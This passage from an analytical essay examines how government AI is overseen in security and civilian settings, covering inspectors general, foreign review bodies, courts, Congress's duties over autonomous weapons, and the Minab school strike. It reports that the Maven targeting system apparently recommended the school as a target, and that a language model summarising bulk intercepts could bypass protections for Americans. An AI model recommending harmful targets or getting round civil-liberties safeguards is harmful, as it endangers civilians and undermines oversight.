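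Even when the 2024 framework was in force, outsiders did not know which programmes came under the security rules and which under the civilian ones, as Patel pointed out. This made it difficult for them to judge whether a programme's safeguards were adequate, because they could not tell which safeguards applied to it.

An inventory also doesn't show what officials do with the systems it lists. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies effectively insulate their decisions from oversight if they create no records of their interactions with AI. This could happen on either side, but it probably does more damage on the security side. Someone who disputes a benefits decision can bring their own letters and payslips, but an inspector looking into a secret watch list has little evidence except what the agency kept.

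### Notice and appeal

The person affected is often a good overseer, because they know things the agency doesn't. If a model places someone at a violent protest when they were in hospital, they can produce the hospital bill. Civilian agencies often don't get this information, because M-25-21 requires them to offer appeals but not to tell people that an AI was involved.

Security agencies can rarely notify the people their decisions affect. The main exception is that American prosecutors must tell defendants when they intend to use evidence from surveillance under FISA, the 1978 foreign intelligence law. A defence lawyer can then challenge the surveillance. But the rule covers how the government obtained the evidence, and it does not require prosecutors to reveal that a model picked the defendant's messages out of a large collection. It also doesn't help someone who loses a job or misses a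 flight but never goes to court.

### Inspectors general and auditors

Inspectors general have similar basic powers in national security and civilian agencies, such as demanding records. The main legal difference is that the secretary of defense and the director of the CIA can stop an inspector general's investigation to protect national security, though they must explain the decision to Congress.

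The Government Accountability Office audits the Pentagon routinely but has had more trouble with the intelligence agencies, which resisted its requests for decades. In 2011, the Director of National Intelligence directed them to cooperate but let them withhold some information about sources, methods and covert action.

GAO's 2026 audit of the Pentagon is good evidence that secrecy doesn't have to prevent a useful public report. The auditors published officials' answers about real projects without naming a weakness an enemy could exploit. A journalist would not have got those answers. But audits are slow, and agencies can ignore the recommendations.

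Inspectors general have also become less secure in their jobs. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A successor who wants to keep the post may hesitate to open an awkward investigation, and this applies to civilian departments too.

### Bodies that review intelligence agencies

The best argument for separate oversight is that specialist reviewers with security clearances can see far more of a spy agency than the public sees of a welfare office. These reviewers can read operational files, interview analysts and sometimes inspect the computer systems directly. Public inventories of civilian AI uses give citizens a few lines about each use, written by the agency itself.

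Some intelligence agencies also need approval in advance. In Britain, a judicial commissioner must approve a minister's warrant before an agency intercepts communications. By contrast, an American civilian agency can put a high-impact AI model into use without outside approval.

Approval usually covers collecting the data but not the model that analyses them, which weakens oversight. A judge may authorise an interception without hearing which software will sort the results or how often it is wrong. Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that using large language models for this work erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties. Many safeguards apply when an analyst looks up a particular American, so they could, for example, be bypassed if a model asked to summarise a million messages described an American whom nobody had looked up.

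The Netherlands has gone further than most countries. Its 2017 intelligence law required advance approval for some automated analysis of communications records from bulk interception, when the aim was to identify people or organisations. The Dutch review committee (CTIVD) checks the intelligence services' work afterwards. In 2022 it examined tools that automatically search open sources and found that the law had too few safeguards for them, given how much personal data they could reach. A temporary law of 2024 moved some checks on cyber operations from before an operation to during it, and gave the committee binding powers in return. Checks during an operation may suit AI better than a single approval at the start, because models and data change while the operation is running.

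In Canada, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) published a study of biometrics at the border in 2022. It observed that departments had limited ability to see how their matching algorithms worked, although they knew and tested how well the algorithms performed. This supports Deeks's point, because NSIRA's clearances gave it access to the departments, but the officials there could not fully see how the software worked. NSIRA has since begun a wider review of how Canadian security agencies use and govern AI.

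The scientists who advise Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner on technology have produced a guide to judging whether a use of AI is proportionate to the intrusion it causes. The guide should help a commissioner ask better questions about a warrant, but it doesn't include assessments of any agency's models.

The public record from these bodies is useful but limited, because it deals more with legal authority and general safeguards than with the accuracy of particular models. The bodies may have tested models and kept the results secret. That would be good oversight, but the public would have to take it on trust.

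The American equivalent is much weaker. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can see classified material, but Congress limited its remit to counterterrorism, so an AI model used to find foreign spies with no link to terrorism may fall outside it. In October 2024 the board was examining the use of AI in counterterrorism, and Patel thought the board could be a template for outside oversight, or even provide it. Three months later President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left one member, two short of a quorum. Staff could finish some existing work, and in 2025 they published a report on facial recognition at airports, but the board cannot open new inquiries without a quorum.

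### Courts

M-25-21 gives nobody a right to sue, but people harmed by civilian AI can sue under other laws. The Idaho claimants relied on the constitutional right to due process. A civilian court can also order an agency to hand over its data and documents, which may give people outside the agency their first look at the model.

Someone who suspects that a security agency's AI has harmed them faces two obstacles in court. They must show that the agency actually did something to them, and the challengers in *Clapper* lost because they could not. The government may then invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of a case if its disclosure would harm national security.

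The Supreme Court set out the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). An Air Force bomber had crashed during a test of secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The Court let the Air Force withhold the report, without reading it first. The report became public about half a century later. It described maintenance problems with the aircraft and gave little detail about the equipment. The courts declined to reopen the case, partly because judges thought that even an unremarkable report might have helped an enemy at the time.

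A challenger who overcomes one of these obstacles can still lose because of the other. In 2021 a federal appeals court accepted that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had enough evidence that the NSA was intercepting its communications to meet the requirement that defeated the *Clapper* challengers. The court still ended the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets.

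American judges can examine security AI when the right plaintiff sues. Anthropic's case in California put a good deal about Claude Gov on the public record, including what the company could and could not see. But Anthropic was suing over harm to its business, and it had a contract, engineers and documents, none of which a person wrongly identified with Claude's help would have had.

### Congress and the weapons directive

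Committees that oversee civilian agencies can question officials in public, publish what they receive and ask outside scientists to check it. The intelligence committees see much more sensitive work, because the law requires intelligence agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed". But a member who learns in a closed briefing that a model is unreliable can't tell voters, and can't easily show the test results to an expert who lacks a clearance.

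The rewriting of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is a good test of what Congress can find out. The Pentagon has disclosed little in public. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). In July 2026 Tan found no reports that the military had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but also no direct statement from the department that it had not.

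Congress has therefore written duties to report into law. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes three:

- Under the defence act for 2024, the secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, and explain it.
- Under the act for 2025, the secretary must report each year, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
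- Under the act for 2026, the secretary must notify Congress of any waiver under the directive.

The duty to report waivers matters because the deputy secretary can skip the senior review of a new weapon in cases of "urgent military need". U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, gives the secretary 30 days to report a waiver, with its rationale, its expected duration and a description of the weapon. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. The duty also applies to any successor directive, so the Pentagon can't avoid it by giving the policy a new number. The Pentagon could still rewrite the directive so that fewer weapons need a review, which would leave fewer waivers to report, but it would have to explain the change.

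These duties give Congress information after a decision. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, tried to get some beforehand. A week after President Trump ordered the rewrite, Gallego (2026) sent Secretary Hegseth six questions and asked for answers within two weeks. The questions included how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including from targeting recommendations by software, whether the Pentagon had staff dedicated to analysing civilian harm from autonomous weapons, and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory. About a week later NOTUS reported that he had not heard back, though his deadline had not yet passed. The larger problem is that a single senator's letter has no legal force. A committee can issue a subpoena, but usually only with the support of the majority.

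The rewrite was due in early September 2026, but people outside the defence committees can't tell whether the Pentagon issued it on time. If it did, the committees should have heard by early October, though the public may not have. If the Pentagon missed the president's deadline, it had no change to report and no statutory duty to explain the delay.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would put the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require autonomous systems to record the data and logic they used to select targets, and the Pentagon to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. NOTUS reported that the Pentagon would have to share details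 of its AI safety testing with Congress.

The House committee's version has less detail, but it has the important advantage that it would cover software that helps people choose targets as well as weapons that choose targets themselves. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. The Arms Control Association was unsure whether the new rules would win final passage.

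The leaders of the Pentagon's planned command for autonomous warfare also intend to discuss its powers with Congress by 31 December, according to the memo that Vincent obtained. Congress must authorise a new combatant command by statute, which gives it a good opportunity to ask for information in return. But the Senate committee also wants such a command, so lawmakers may be reluctant to delay it. The memo's fallback, delegating existing powers, would also weaken their position.

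### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that a United Nations mission put the death toll at 157 and found grounds to believe that the strike was an American war crime. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that the Pentagon opened an investigation in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, Newsweek reported.

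The American military had not officially acknowledged responsibility by September, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). So even for the source of the missiles, which is one of the better-established facts, the evidence comes only from the UN mission and from reporting.

Almost everything the public knows about AI's part in the strike comes from the press. A Bloomberg investigation published in September cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, who blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. It also reported that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, had recommended the school site as a target. Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

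Bloomberg's account is plausible and detailed, and officials who worked on the review are in a good position to know. But outsiders can't check whether those officials described the findings fairly or whether other officials disagreed. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates this account by presenting one of several reported causes as an official conclusion, which the Pentagon has never published.

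People better placed to know have not settled the matter either. David Petraeus, a retired general who knows how such strikes work, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. NOTUS noted reports that Claude had helped orchestrate about 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web.

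Even proof that a human approved the strike would not answer the most important questions, which are whether the software or a person put the school on the list, how old the images were and whether the officer knew, and whether someone spent an hour or ten seconds checking the target. A person who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may be formally in charge but mostly defer to the software.

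Nine months after Minab, the public had no report comparable to the one released after a fatal civilian accident in 2018. In March of that year, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. About ten weeks later, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, reported that the car's sensors had detected her about six seconds before the impact, and that Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving.

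It would be unfair to expect a wartime investigation to move at the same pace. Detailed findings could help Iran hide real targets, and investigators could not examine the site freely. Armies also withheld investigations of mistaken strikes long before they used AI, so separate AI principles did not create this secrecy. But the age of the satellite image and the time a person spent on the target seem unlikely to help Iran much, so the Pentagon could publish both and keep the rest secret.

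The separation affected what Congress was entitled to be told. The three reporting duties owed to Congress cover the weapons directive, and a system that recommends targets to a human is not an autonomous weapon under that directive. Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* observed in April that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or their reliability. The most consequential military AI of the war may therefore have been covered by neither the rules for civilian software nor the rules for weapons.

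Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. Without the findings, outsiders can't tell whether expanding the use of AI will help. It could be a sensible correction if AI is good at noticing that a building has become a school, or it could repeat the original mistake if people already trusted the software too much.

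### Proposed remedies

Most of the proposals are meant to give people outside the agency more information without publishing secrets. Some have already been used in surveillance law.

Oversight needs reviewers with both clearances and technical expertise, because a reviewer who can't read a test report has to rely on the agency's explanation of it. Patel wanted agencies to reserve some of their new AI specialists for oversight. Since 2015 the FISA court has been able to appoint outside advisers with clearances, including experts in communications technology. In 2018 a judge who had heard from such advisers found that the FBI's procedures for searching intercepted data were unlawful, and an appeals panel largely agreed. The FBI then had to record which searches were about Americans, and why. This is encouraging, but reviewers also need money. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational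 testing office to evaluate autonomous systems in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds the same year.

The Director of National Intelligence publishes unclassified surveillance statistics each year, including how many times the FBI searched foreign intelligence data for information about Americans. The count fell from almost 3 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023, after the FBI tightened its search system. The statistics don't show whether the remaining searches were justified, but they reveal the scale of the practice without exposing a target. An agency could publish similar figures for AI, such as how many high-impact systems it uses, how many have passed an independent test and how many it has withdrawn.

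The 2024 framework required some useful reports, and President Trump ended them with one sentence. A reporting duty in a statute lasts until Congress changes it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could put the weapons directive into law, or require notices about the Pentagon's use of AI models as well as autonomous weapons. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date within six months. That is a good reason not to write detailed test methods into law, but a duty to report failures would stay relevant much longer.

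In the Just Security collection, Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, objected that intelligence agencies would be "grading" their own homework if they both granted waivers and oversaw them. She suggested a mandatory external board and thought whistleblower protection was hardly a substitute. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, also argues for wider coverage and independent oversight under the Privacy Act. But a president could disable an external board, as one did with the privacy board within days of taking office. GAO is better protected because only Congress can remove its head, who serves a 15-year term.

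Deeks would prefer a statute on high-risk national security AI. Failing that, she suggests that several agencies review such uses together, as they reportedly do for targeted killings and offensive cyber operations. This would not replace outside oversight, because the president would still control all the agencies involved. But before a strike or an arrest, the agency that wanted to use the model would have to defend it to officials from other agencies who were cleared to ask how it had performed in testing.
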